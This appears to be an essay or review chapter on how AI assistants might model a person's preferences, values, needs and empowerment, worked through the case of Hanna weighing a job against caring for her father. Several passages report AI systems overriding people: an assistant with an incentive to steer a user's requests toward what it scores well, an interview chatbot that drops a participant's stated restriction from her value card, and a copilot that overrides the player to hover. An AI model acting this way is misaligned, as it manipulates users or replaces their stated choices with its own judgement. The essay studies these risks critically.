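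The simplest utility function for choosing between the remaining plans gives weight w to Hanna's time with her father and 1 − w to her work. The fortnightly plan then scores 9 − 4w and staying scores 3 + 5w, so the preferred plan changes at w = 2/3. An assistant that estimated w at 0.65 from her calendar would favour moving, and one that estimated 0.68 would favour staying. A model that keeps the two scores separate would leave these plans unranked, which more accurately describes Hanna's preferences on Tuesday night.

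The deeper objection is that a preference doesn't include the reasons for it. Hanna might rank staying above leaving because she enjoys her father's company or because she fears her brother's reproaches. If her brother then offers to move in with their father, the first reason still applies but the second doesn't. An assistant that knows only her ranking can't predict how the offer will affect her preference.

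Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages, called Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide. A person first judges the options separately by each concept she cares about, such as loyalty or good work. She then weighs these judgements against each other where she can, in a way that depends on the situation, and may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking. Language models could supply approximate versions of the concepts, since they have learned from human text how people use words like "loyal" and "helpful". In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still considered language models on their own to be poor stand-ins for people, and wanted to build them into a more structured model of human thought.

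### Whether a rational machine needs a single scale

Decision theorists have a well-known argument that rational agents must be able to rank all their options. Suppose Hanna holds the offer with the small pay rise from Chang's argument, and can't rank either version of the job against staying. She might give up the improved offer to stay, which she doesn't regard as a loss, and later give up staying for the original offer, ending up with something plainly worse than she started with. Elliott Thornley answers that this can't happen if she never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopt his answer. So gaps in her preferences need not be a fault, and designers could build a machine with such gaps too.

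Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons to want an AI system that does not rank every outcome against every other. First, a system that must rank all careers may push a person towards the one it ranks highest before she has formed any preference between them. Second, it may gain from changing what she asks for. Suppose an assistant scores each kind of request by a separate rule and aims for the highest total over time. If it scores better on drafting letters than on helping her think, it has an incentive to move her on to a letter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that ranks outcomes only within a given sequence of requests, not between sequences, so that it gains nothing by steering her from one to another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

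### The standards of a good assistant

Preferences also change, so they are difficult to aim at. When Hanna changes her mind because she has learned something, an assistant can aim at her informed preferences. But she may also change because she has practised a new way of life or adapted to a bad situation, and then neither set of preferences is better informed than the other. McKinlay and colleagues conclude from their review that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and machines, which suits changing preferences better than a fixed target does.

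Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with the standards of its role. They say a good assistant remains unsure of what the person wants and doesn't carelessly apply preferences from one setting to another. It recognises hard choices and helps the person make an informed decision, without pretending to know which option is best. It can put the person's values ahead of a passing request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, who in Hanna's case include her father. Matching preferences is still adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort.

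They think that developers partly do this already. The people who compare answers during training usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, rather than report what they would want for themselves. On this reading, their comparisons teach the model a standard of good assistance, and the term "preference model" is misleading.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate the norms that set that standard. They oppose simply averaging judgements, because if most of the judges overlook a form of discrimination, the system will too. If negotiation works, it protects Hanna's father and her neighbours, but it also means that other people decide what counts as helping Hanna.

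### The best case for preferences

The economist John Harsanyi held that only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately determine what is good for her. This principle protects Hanna because a preference doesn't include the reasons behind it. She can refuse the job because she dislikes the station in the other city, and nobody is entitled to call that reason inadequate. An assistant with a detailed model of her values has more room to disagree. It could conclude that refusing the job betrays her commitment to good work, and treat her decision as a lapse.

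Harsanyi himself weakened the principle by appealing to people's "true" preferences. These are close to the informed preferences Gabriel considers, and they leave just as much to the assistant's interpretation. Hanna can at least inspect and correct a list of stated values.

The defence treats two separate claims as one. The objections above seriously weaken the claim that preferences describe what Hanna cares about, but they don't affect the claim that her decision should stand once she has made it. An assistant can use a detailed model of her values to advise her and still send the letter she chose to send.

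### What people need

A need, unlike a preference, can go unmet without the person noticing. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, proposes three psychological needs. Autonomy is acting from one's own will, competence is being effective at what one does, and relatedness is connection to others. Deci and Ryan call these needs because, in their view, people do worse without them regardless of what those people say they want. Autonomy in this sense is different from independence. Hanna can look after her father every day and still be autonomous, provided she endorses doing so. If she moves four hours away only because her friends called her a coward, she lacks autonomy.

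The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef separated needs from satisfiers, the means by which people meet them. He listed nine needs (subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom) and held that they are the same in every culture, while satisfiers differ. Hanna's father needs protection, and having Hanna live ten minutes away is only one way to provide it. A wrist alarm or a neighbour with a key might also protect him, but the alarm would not give him affection. Max-Neef also noticed that some satisfiers meet one need and obstruct others. His examples include paternalism and the overprotective family, which provide protection at the expense of understanding, participation, identity and freedom.

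That distinction is useful to an assistant because evidence that someone has a need is much weaker evidence for any particular way of meeting it. An assistant may have good grounds for concluding that someone needs company, but almost never for concluding that they need to join a particular choir.

The capability approach focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) sets out the approach's central distinction, between functionings and capabilities. Functionings are achievements, which Amartya Sen describes as "the various things a person may value doing or being", and capabilities are the real freedoms to achieve them. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves are equally hungry, but only the one who fasts could eat. Martha Nussbaum, quoted in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), stresses that people may leave a capability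 unused and that "the choice is theirs".

For Hanna, the approach means making sure she could have friends in the new city and letting her decide whether to see them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points to Alex London and Hoda Heidari's formal account of AI assistance, which defines well-being through capabilities and functionings. Their account distinguishes trivial help from help that advances a person's plan of life.

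None of these theories is neutral, because someone has to draw up the list. In Nussbaum's version, no one can remove a central capability from it without violating human dignity, and she says openly that her approach is ethical from the start. That ethical stance is easier to accept in a standard for judging governments and institutions, the approach's original use, than in an assistant's judgement of one woman's life.

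### When she denies the need

Suppose Hanna writes that she doesn't need people around her and will be perfectly happy alone in the new city. From her daily messages to three friends, her assistant infers that she needs company. Paternalism, in its usual sense, means interfering with someone's choices for her own good and against her will. The inference alone doesn't interfere with Hanna's choices, although some philosophers think paternalism is wrong partly because it insults a person by judging that she can't manage her own life. Hiding quiet flats from her search results would clearly be paternalistic, but the assistant could say once that she seems to rely on those three friends and ask how she would keep in touch with them without being paternalistic.

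Attributing a need that someone denies therefore seems acceptable within limits. The assistant should have good evidence that people in general suffer when the need is unmet, and some evidence about her in particular. It should tell her what it believes and why, and let her choose how to meet the need, since she may do so by phone or through her colleagues.

Hanna's denial also has to count as evidence. People adapt to deprivation, so a denial can be mistaken. But if the assistant treated every denial as another symptom of deprivation, nothing Hanna said could change its conclusion, and asking her would be a formality. If she has heard the concern and rejected it, the assistant should drop the subject until something new happens.

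Self-determination theory adds a reason for restraint, because it counts autonomy as a basic need. An assistant that pressured Hanna to spend time with people would frustrate her need for autonomy to satisfy her need for relatedness. These limits apply when she is capable of deciding, and they don't settle what to do in an emergency.

### Values as what people attend to

Words like "family" and "honesty" are too vague to guide an assistant. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to make values specific by asking which criteria people pay attention to when they choose. They call each criterion an attentional policy. In their example, someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend looks for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Being open matters only as a means, but intimacy is part of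 what she cherishes about friendship, so attending to it is, for her, part of living well. Klingefjord and colleagues call criteria like intimacy constitutive, and define a value as a set of constitutive criteria that a person often uses together in a certain kind of choice.

Each value is written on a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Honesty covers several values, each with its own card. On one card, a person attends to the strength of the evidence for her claims, on another to ways her listener might misunderstand her, and on a third to whether her words match her feelings. Three people who say they value honesty may therefore want quite different things from an assistant.

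*Full-Stack Alignment*, published in December 2025, counts these cards among what it calls thick models of value. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "loyal" do, and thin if it only evaluates, as "better" does. Edelman and colleagues want models that can distinguish values from addictions, fads and social pressure, represent values that people hold collectively, and carry over sensibly to new situations. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says.

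They propose several ways to add this structure. Designers can restrict what counts as a value, as the cards do by excluding things that are only a means to something else. They can require that a value be linked to real practices or to situations a person has struggled with. They can also check whether a standard remains helpful from many points of view, and accept a new value only if it improves on an older one, for example by correcting an oversight.

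Edelman and colleagues also criticise the common practice of writing values as plain text. Suppose a developer tells an assistant to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The assistant could give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without answering, and each is helpful in some sense. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the model may interpret it differently next time.

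Value cards are also text, so their extra structure comes from the limits on what they may contain and the recorded relations between them. A language model still has to interpret every line. The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Its core authors include Zhi-Xuan and the moral graph study's three authors, so the agreement between these works comes from within one research programme.

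### From an interview to a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues collected cards through a procedure they call moral graph elicitation. The procedure maps which values people consider wiser than others in particular circumstances, and they aim to train a model on this map.

Each participant first chooses a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT. In the study, the questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and a chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviews them. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing it protects. It may also ask for a story from the participant's life, or ask what someone they admire would pay attention to.

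When the chatbot has a list of things the participant attends to, it checks that they matter for their own sake. A further prompt then turns the list into a card, and the system looks for an existing card with the same meaning. If it finds one, it shows the participant that card and asks how well it fits. Otherwise, it adds the new card to the collection, and the participant can ask for changes.

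The next step compares values. A language model writes short stories, each about a fictional person who used to choose by one card and now chooses by another. Participants read three such stories and say whether the person became wiser. "Wiser" means that, in a given context, the new value makes the old one unnecessary because it clarifies what was important about the old value or balances it with something else. In the homework case, participants judged that a parent who moves from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity becomes wiser, because both are meant to create a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity does so more effectively.

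If a majority agrees, the system draws an arrow from the first card to the second and labels it with the context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The cards and arrows form the moral graph. PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, then finds the leading values for each context. It counts indirect support, so if people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the votes for A also help D.

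### What 500 Americans made of it

The study recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a card. The study produced a graph of 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, where the arrows led back to their starting point. Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first answers sounded ideological were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else. In two comparison studies of 300 people each, participants voted on written statements, a method Anthropic had used earlier to collect public principles for Claude, and they rated that process lower on all the relevant questions.

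This is decent evidence that ordinary people can state their values in this form and like doing so. The evidence that the graph captures wisdom is much weaker. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who agreed may have been responding to good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise this risk and say further work must measure how much a convincing story sways people. An obvious check would be to also write stories in which each change runs in the opposite direction.

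Some of the other results also support less than they seem to. Participants approved cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2%). The paper takes this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations, but the similar rates aren't surprising, because the system had first selected cards close in meaning to each participant's own. The paper also reports that 89% of participants thought their value's position in the graph was fair. An appendix describes what appears to be the same figure as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, a much stronger claim.

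One interview in the paper shows how the method can attribute views to people that they didn't express. A Christian woman who opposed abortion said she consults the Bible when deciding. The chatbot gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. She refused again. After more reassurance, she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

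Her value then went into the shared graph, which was meant to shape a model's answers to everyone, but the card leaves out the restriction she had insisted on three times. The paper presents the interview as a success because the process got past her slogans to what she attends to. Many people will prefer this more tolerant version of her value, but it isn't the one she stated, and an interviewer that removes her objection is making a judgement in her place.

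Klingefjord and colleagues mention further limits. Their sample was American, and the best values for a human adviser may not suit a machine in the same position. Some conflicts are about power, and finding a wiser value will not reconcile the two sides.

It is still unclear whether models reliably keep to such values. The 2024 study demonstrated the cards in a conversation between one of its authors and a prompted GPT-4, but had not yet tested a model trained on the graph. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed the main open questions: whether values elicited in this way can guide an assistant in ways users would endorse, how consistently language models apply values across contexts, and whether larger models do better. The agency benchmark by Sturgeon and colleagues doesn't answer these questions, because it measures how far assistants support users in general, not whether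 they follow one person's stated values. A suitable test would give a model Hanna's cards, vary the situation and the wording, and ask her afterwards which answers she stands behind.

### Hanna's cards

In such an interview, Hanna's assistant would ask what she paid attention to when she cancelled those two weekends. Perhaps she listens for a flatness in her father's voice that means he has had a bad day, and looks for tasks he would never ask her to do and for something they can still enjoy together. She would want to attend to these things even if a carer covered all the practical work, so they belong on a card. Her applications to the other city might produce a second card, about unsolved problems and colleagues she can learn from.

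Her salary would appear on neither card, because it is only a means. The cards describe her values better without it, but they are an incomplete basis for her decision because the salary might pay for the carer.

The assistant could then ask whether some of her values improve on others. Suppose she used to visit her father every Sunday because a daughter should, and now visits when she can be useful or good company. If she considers the new value wiser for someone with a frail parent, she has added an arrow from the old value to the new one in her own graph. There may be no arrow between the card about her father and the card about her work. Participants in the study likewise saw neither igniting a child's curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment as the wiser choice.

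The method doesn't decide the matter at such a gap, but it helps her ask better questions. The card about her father mentions noticing bad days and sharing pleasures, and neither obviously requires living ten minutes away. She could ask the employer to let her spend one week a month at her father's house, or ask her father which visits he enjoys most. If the bad days come without warning, the card supports staying more strongly than a general value like "family" would.

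A graph built from strangers' votes needs more care. If most participants judged that living one's own life is wiser than filial duty, an assistant trained on their graph would favour the job before Hanna had told it anything. That may be tolerable in a general chatbot that has no information about the person asking. Hanna's own assistant should treat the majority's judgements as other people's advice, tell her where they come from, and work from the cards she has approved. If she decides on Friday for a reason that isn't on any of her cards, it should correct the cards and send her answer.

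## Building a model of one person by asking and predicting

Hanna's cards would come from an interview, but an assistant with years of her messages could also draft them without asking her anything. Asking takes her time and works only as well as she understands what she wants. Predicting requires no effort from her, but she may never learn what the assistant has concluded about her.

### Choosing what to ask

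People who write down what they want often leave things out or get them wrong. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a participant who wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, and then accepted one ending in .edu. To address this, the paper's method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), has a language model ask the person questions. GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and writes the next question, which may be a yes-or-no question, an open one, or an invented case for the person to judge. GPT-4 then uses the transcript to estimate how likely the person is to say yes to new cases.

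The study's 388 participants had five minutes to explain which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. In six of ten comparisons, GATE predicted their later answers better than paragraphs they wrote themselves. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for the bread question. Participants generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a paragraph.

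GPT-4 picked these questions without calculating anything, because the prompt only asked for questions that were informative and easy to answer. Bayesian experimental design calculates how informative a question is likely to be. Its central measure is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. The expected gain from a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits and is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. Four equally likely possibilities, for example, have an entropy of 2 bits.

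Suppose the assistant considers four reasons equally likely to be holding Hanna back from the job: her father might fall with nobody there, she would miss his company, her brother would reproach her, or she has doubts about the job itself. These four possibilities amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. The assistant could ask whether she would go if her father wore an alarm that called for help. She would say yes if the falls are her reason and no otherwise. A yes has probability 1/4 and leaves no uncertainty. A no has probability 3/4 and leaves three equally likely reasons, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the expected gain from asking is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

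The assistant could instead ask whether she would go if her brother moved in with their father. She would say yes if she fears a fall or her brother's reproaches, and no otherwise. Either answer leaves two possible reasons, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so this question gives the assistant 1 bit of information and is the better one.

The ranking depends on what the assistant already believes. If it gives the falls a probability of 1/2 and the other reasons 1/6 each, the alarm question gains 1 bit and the brother question 0.92. The ranking also depends on how well Hanna can answer. If the reasons are equally likely again but she misjudges her own reaction to the brother question one time in ten, that question's gain drops to 0.53 bits, and the alarm question is better as long as she can answer it reliably.

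The formula counts uncertainty about her reasons even where it makes no difference to her decision. Like the assistance game, it also can't uncover a reason that isn't on its list. An open question could reveal one, so it seems sensible to start there and apply the formula afterwards. Language models need help with both steps. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) cites evidence that they ask poor questions in guessing games and lose track of what they have learned. It reports that models improved when trained on a Bayesian agent that picks the question with the largest expected gain, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks left out of the training.

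Questions can also change what a person wants. Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. That is some reassurance when the questions are about articles or email addresses, but Hanna may never have thought of her brother moving in until the assistant asked about it.

### Predicting what a person would say

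In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games. To simulate each person, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

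The 2024 version became known for an accuracy of 85%. This figure was the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers. The revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, includes figures that help readers interpret such a ratio.

| Source of the answers | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic data | 60.4% |
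| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview simulation reaches 87% of people's own consistency, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would reach 75%. The interview closes half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and adding survey answers closes about two thirds of it. This is a real gain in knowledge about individuals, but a much smaller one than the 87% figure suggests.

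Richer data did not improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for simulations with the richest data, 0.27 for simulations from demographic data, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulations' choices were closer than people's to those that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. For predicting Hanna's decision, the lack of improvement in the games is the study's most important result.

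Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative overall result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their digital twins were language models, each given detailed information about one person to simulate that person's behaviour. This information included the person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale would score 0.83.

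The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about the person scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. Their answers correlated with the real ones at about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone, though both correlations are low. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, and behaved more rationally than people.

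The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which people talk about in a two-hour interview on their lives, whereas Peng and colleagues tested reactions to unfamiliar situations. Newer models may also explain part of the difference. When Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's tests, simulations built from demographic data resembled a generic person more than the individual. Simulations built from interviews and surveys matched the individual 73% of the time and the generic person 64% of the time.

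Hanna's assistant has records of her messages and computer use, but neither study built its models from that kind of data. These records cover more of her life than an interview would, but she didn't create them to explain herself, and the assistant could easily mistake a joke to a friend for a plan.

### When nobody can ask the person

The case for predicting what a person wants is strongest when they cannot be asked. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) opens with a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and doctors ask her family whether to continue tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

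In many countries, relatives are supposed to decide such cases by substituted judgement, choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the question. Earp and colleagues report that when the best treatment is unclear, relatives predict the patient's choice only slightly better than chance. According to *I Wish I Knew*, even earlier conversations about end-of-life care may not make them much more accurate.

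An older proposal would predict a patient's choice from data such as age, education and religion. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces its roots to 2007. Critics object that this approach treats the patient as a typical member of her groups, regardless of her own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. Developers would further train a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and health records, and on any questionnaires she completed while well. The model would estimate which treatment she would want, how much she would want her family involved, and how sure she would be.

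Such a model could identify a patient who disagrees with most people like her. It might also relieve relatives who feel solely responsible for a death, and help represent the wishes of patients who have no relatives. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning how often families don't know patients' wishes.

Nobody has yet published a test of a full P4, but two of its critics helped build simpler predictors that are not language models trained on personal writing. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues, used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models, including one that used only demographic data, beat the participants' own partners. Here too, the baseline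 is the accuracy of always guessing the majority's answer, so how impressive 70.6% is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest that a medical version of the two-hour interview might do better, and that it would beat most relatives if it reached about 85% accuracy. But that 85% is Park's ratio, which can't be compared with the share of cases relatives get right. The comparable figure for the interview in the revised study is 69.4%, for survey questions with no life at stake.

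Predictions of a patient's wishes are hard to test because the patient can't confirm them. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports on a planned accuracy test with patient data from Harborview, where the researcher can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later confirm it. Earp and colleagues note that the illness may also have changed a patient who recovers. They propose asking healthy people about hypothetical cases and comparing predictions with the wishes of people close to losing capacity.

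### Whether the prediction is hers, and who decides

Many critics doubt that the data would express the patient's own values. People present a curated self on social media, and may hide what they think for fear of judgement. The model might also attribute to her views that are common in its general training data. Earp and colleagues reply that people also present themselves selectively in medical directives, that developers could leave social media out, and that training choices affect how much weight the model gives her own data. The first reply shows that the problem isn't unique to the P4, but it doesn't make social media posts better evidence.

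Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents the doubt as a dilemma. If the patient's records contain evidence of what she wanted, her family should read it directly, with its date and context. If they don't, the model will still produce a fluent answer, but it will base that answer on patterns in other people's text. Marchegiani instead proposes a retriever that finds relevant statements and presents them word for word, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment. The next of kin then decide with the doctors.

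The dilemma is persuasive about transparency, but it overlooks answers that a person never stated but that can be inferred from what they said. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. A patient may never have mentioned tube feeding but may often have written letters about what made her life worth living. Inferring her wishes from those letters is different from guessing them from her age. A retriever could still show the family the letters and let them draw the inference, which seems better whenever they have time to read.

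Other critics worry that people facing an unbearable question may treat the model's number as the answer, and that relatives who disagree might feel they have to prove the model wrong. Earp and colleagues respond that using the model should be optional, that families and clinicians should remain responsible for the decision, and that clinicians already expect relatives to explain their views. They add that a disagreement might reveal that a relative is following their own wishes rather than the patient's. That could help the patient, but it also gives the model the influence the critics fear.

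Earp and colleagues also accept the suggestion that the P4 should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. Their example is a patient who would have refused intravenous drugs only because of a morbid fear of needles. Few people would want such a fear to determine their treatment. But if the model is meant to predict what fits her values rather than what she would choose, comparing its predictions with people's stated choices can't show whether it is right. Somebody also has to judge which of her reasons count, which makes the question of authority harder to settle.

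### Being held to an earlier self

The case for the P4 depends on the patient being unable to speak, but Hanna can speak, and she is still changing. If her assistant learns from ten years of records, it learns mostly about a daughter who rearranged her life around her father. It may then offer a draft refusal before a draft acceptance and list carers before flats. If she accepts the options it puts first, her choices become further evidence for the profile it built from those records.

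Greene and Shmueli (2020), in *Beyond Our Behavior*, describe how recommender systems, which suggest films or products, reduce people to records of their behaviour. Companies choose which behaviour to log, often for commercial reasons, and patterns in the data may reflect an app's design more than anyone's preferences. Greene and Shmueli also reject the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that a person is her information, partly because people can refuse the labels others give them.

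Their alternative standard is narrative accuracy, which is how well a person's own account of her life fits both the data about her and the system's recommendations. This is close to Korsgaard's idea of practical identities, since it lets Hanna say that she cancelled those weekends as a daughter but has always been an engineer too. Her account can also be flattering or mistaken, so the assistant could keep it alongside the record without letting either replace the other.

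Even an accurate profile goes out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, and concludes that a prediction should be only one part of a decision.

### Inspecting, correcting and overruling the model

Hanna needs to be able to read her profile to correct it. Further training on her messages spreads them through a model's parameters, and Marchegiani argues that nobody can then tell from an answer whether it is based on her own words. A list of plain statements, each linked to the dated message it came from, would be much easier to check. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites an old email as its reason for a prediction. The citation helps only if someone can open the email, because language models can also invent their reasons.

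People need to be able to correct interpretations as well as facts. The calendar correctly shows that Hanna cancelled two weekends away, but perhaps she was glad of an excuse not to travel. Greene and Shmueli want people to have a say in how recorded events are interpreted, and they base this on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. In medicine, Earp and colleagues welcome a proposal to let the P4 fill in a person's advance directive, a document that records treatment wishes, while she is still well and can edit or approve it. This may be the best use of the P4, because it turns a prediction into a draft she can reject.

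Old evidence should also count for less. Earp and colleagues would honour a person's request to leave out posts from more than a decade ago that no longer reflect who they are. An assistant could discount old messages automatically by halving their weight every two years, so that a ten-year-old message counts 1/32 as much as a new one. But Hanna may have promised her mother ten years ago to look after her father, and still mean it. Asking her about an important old statement would be safer than discounting it automatically.

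Finally, Hanna needs to be able to decide against the prediction. Earp and colleagues want people to choose in advance whether to have a P4, which data it may use, and how much weight it gets against their relatives' views. For Hanna the rule can be simpler, because the assistant can ask her. If it is 95% sure she will refuse the job and she accepts, it should send the acceptance without making her explain why. Otherwise she would bear the burden of proof in a decision about her own life, as critics fear relatives would with a P4.

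## Helping by widening what a person can do

An assistant can be useful to Hanna without predicting whether she will take the job. It could ask the employer whether she might start a month later, and find out which carers near her father have free places. Whatever she decides on Friday, she would have more options than she had on Tuesday. Some researchers want to make this kind of help a machine's main objective. The assistant would act to give the person's actions more effect on what happens next, without inferring her goals as it would in an assistance game.

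### Counting what someone can bring about

Researchers measure this effect as empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Let A be the action or series of actions a person takes, and S the state of the world some time later. The mutual information I(A; S) is the entropy of S minus the average entropy of S once A is known. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) over all the ways the person might choose her actions. It therefore measures what she could bring about, regardless of what she is likely to do.

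Suppose Hanna's father can walk from his armchair to any of four rooms. If he picks each equally often, the entropy of where he ends up is 2 bits. Knowing his choice tells an observer which room he will reach, so no entropy remains and the mutual information between choice and room is 2 bits. He can't raise it by favouring some rooms, because four outcomes have at most 2 bits of entropy, so his empowerment is 2 bits. If a household robot then unlocks the garden door and he can reach eight places, his empowerment rises to 3 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the general rule that, when the results of actions are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes an observer can tell apart.

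Another door to the same garden would add nothing, because it leads nowhere new. Unreliable actions count for less. If a stairlift with two buttons goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, the buttons give him 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. If the robot carries him wherever it likes, he has no empowerment, however many places he visits, because his actions don't affect where he goes.

### Blocks, a spacecraft and a kitchen

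Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), tested this on a grid where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person. One assistant moved blocks to raise the person's empowerment, and others guessed which square the person wanted to reach. With the person in the centre of the grid, a guessing assistant that chose between two squares, one of them correct, always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When a guessing assistant considered every square, the person reached the goal in only half of the trials. It sometimes pushed a block onto the goal, leaving the person beside the block with no move that could correct the mistake. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average.

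Computing empowerment exactly takes too long while a person is playing, so Du and colleagues used a proxy in their study with people. From each position, the computer simulates ten random sequences of moves and measures how widely the final positions vary. Twenty participants landed a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot that could change their inputs but couldn't see the landing site. They succeeded 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also earned reward for higher proxy values. They reported somewhat more control with the second copilot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

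When the researchers gave the proxy too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Hovering keeps the craft stable and leaves it free to move to other positions, but the player wanted to land.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the proxy with an estimate that works in more complicated settings. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations, trains neural networks to compare how likely a later state is given what the person just did with how likely it is without that information. If a dish reaches the counter with probability 0.8 after the person picks up a plate but 0.4 overall, the action contributed log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. The average over many actions and later states is the mutual information, which the assistant receives as reward.

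In Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes, the method scored 91 with a simulated partner in a cramped kitchen. An assistant that moved at random scored 69, one that inferred rewards scored 39, and one using the older proxy scored 5. In another kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people. They prove that more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of a person's average reward, but only over long horizons and if her possible goals are spread evenly over all states.

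The estimate covers "effective empowerment", the influence of the actions a person tends to take. This restriction makes it practical to compute, but an option the person never uses adds nothing. If someone has given up applying for jobs elsewhere, the measure would barely rise when such jobs opened up.

### Leaving design decisions to the programmer

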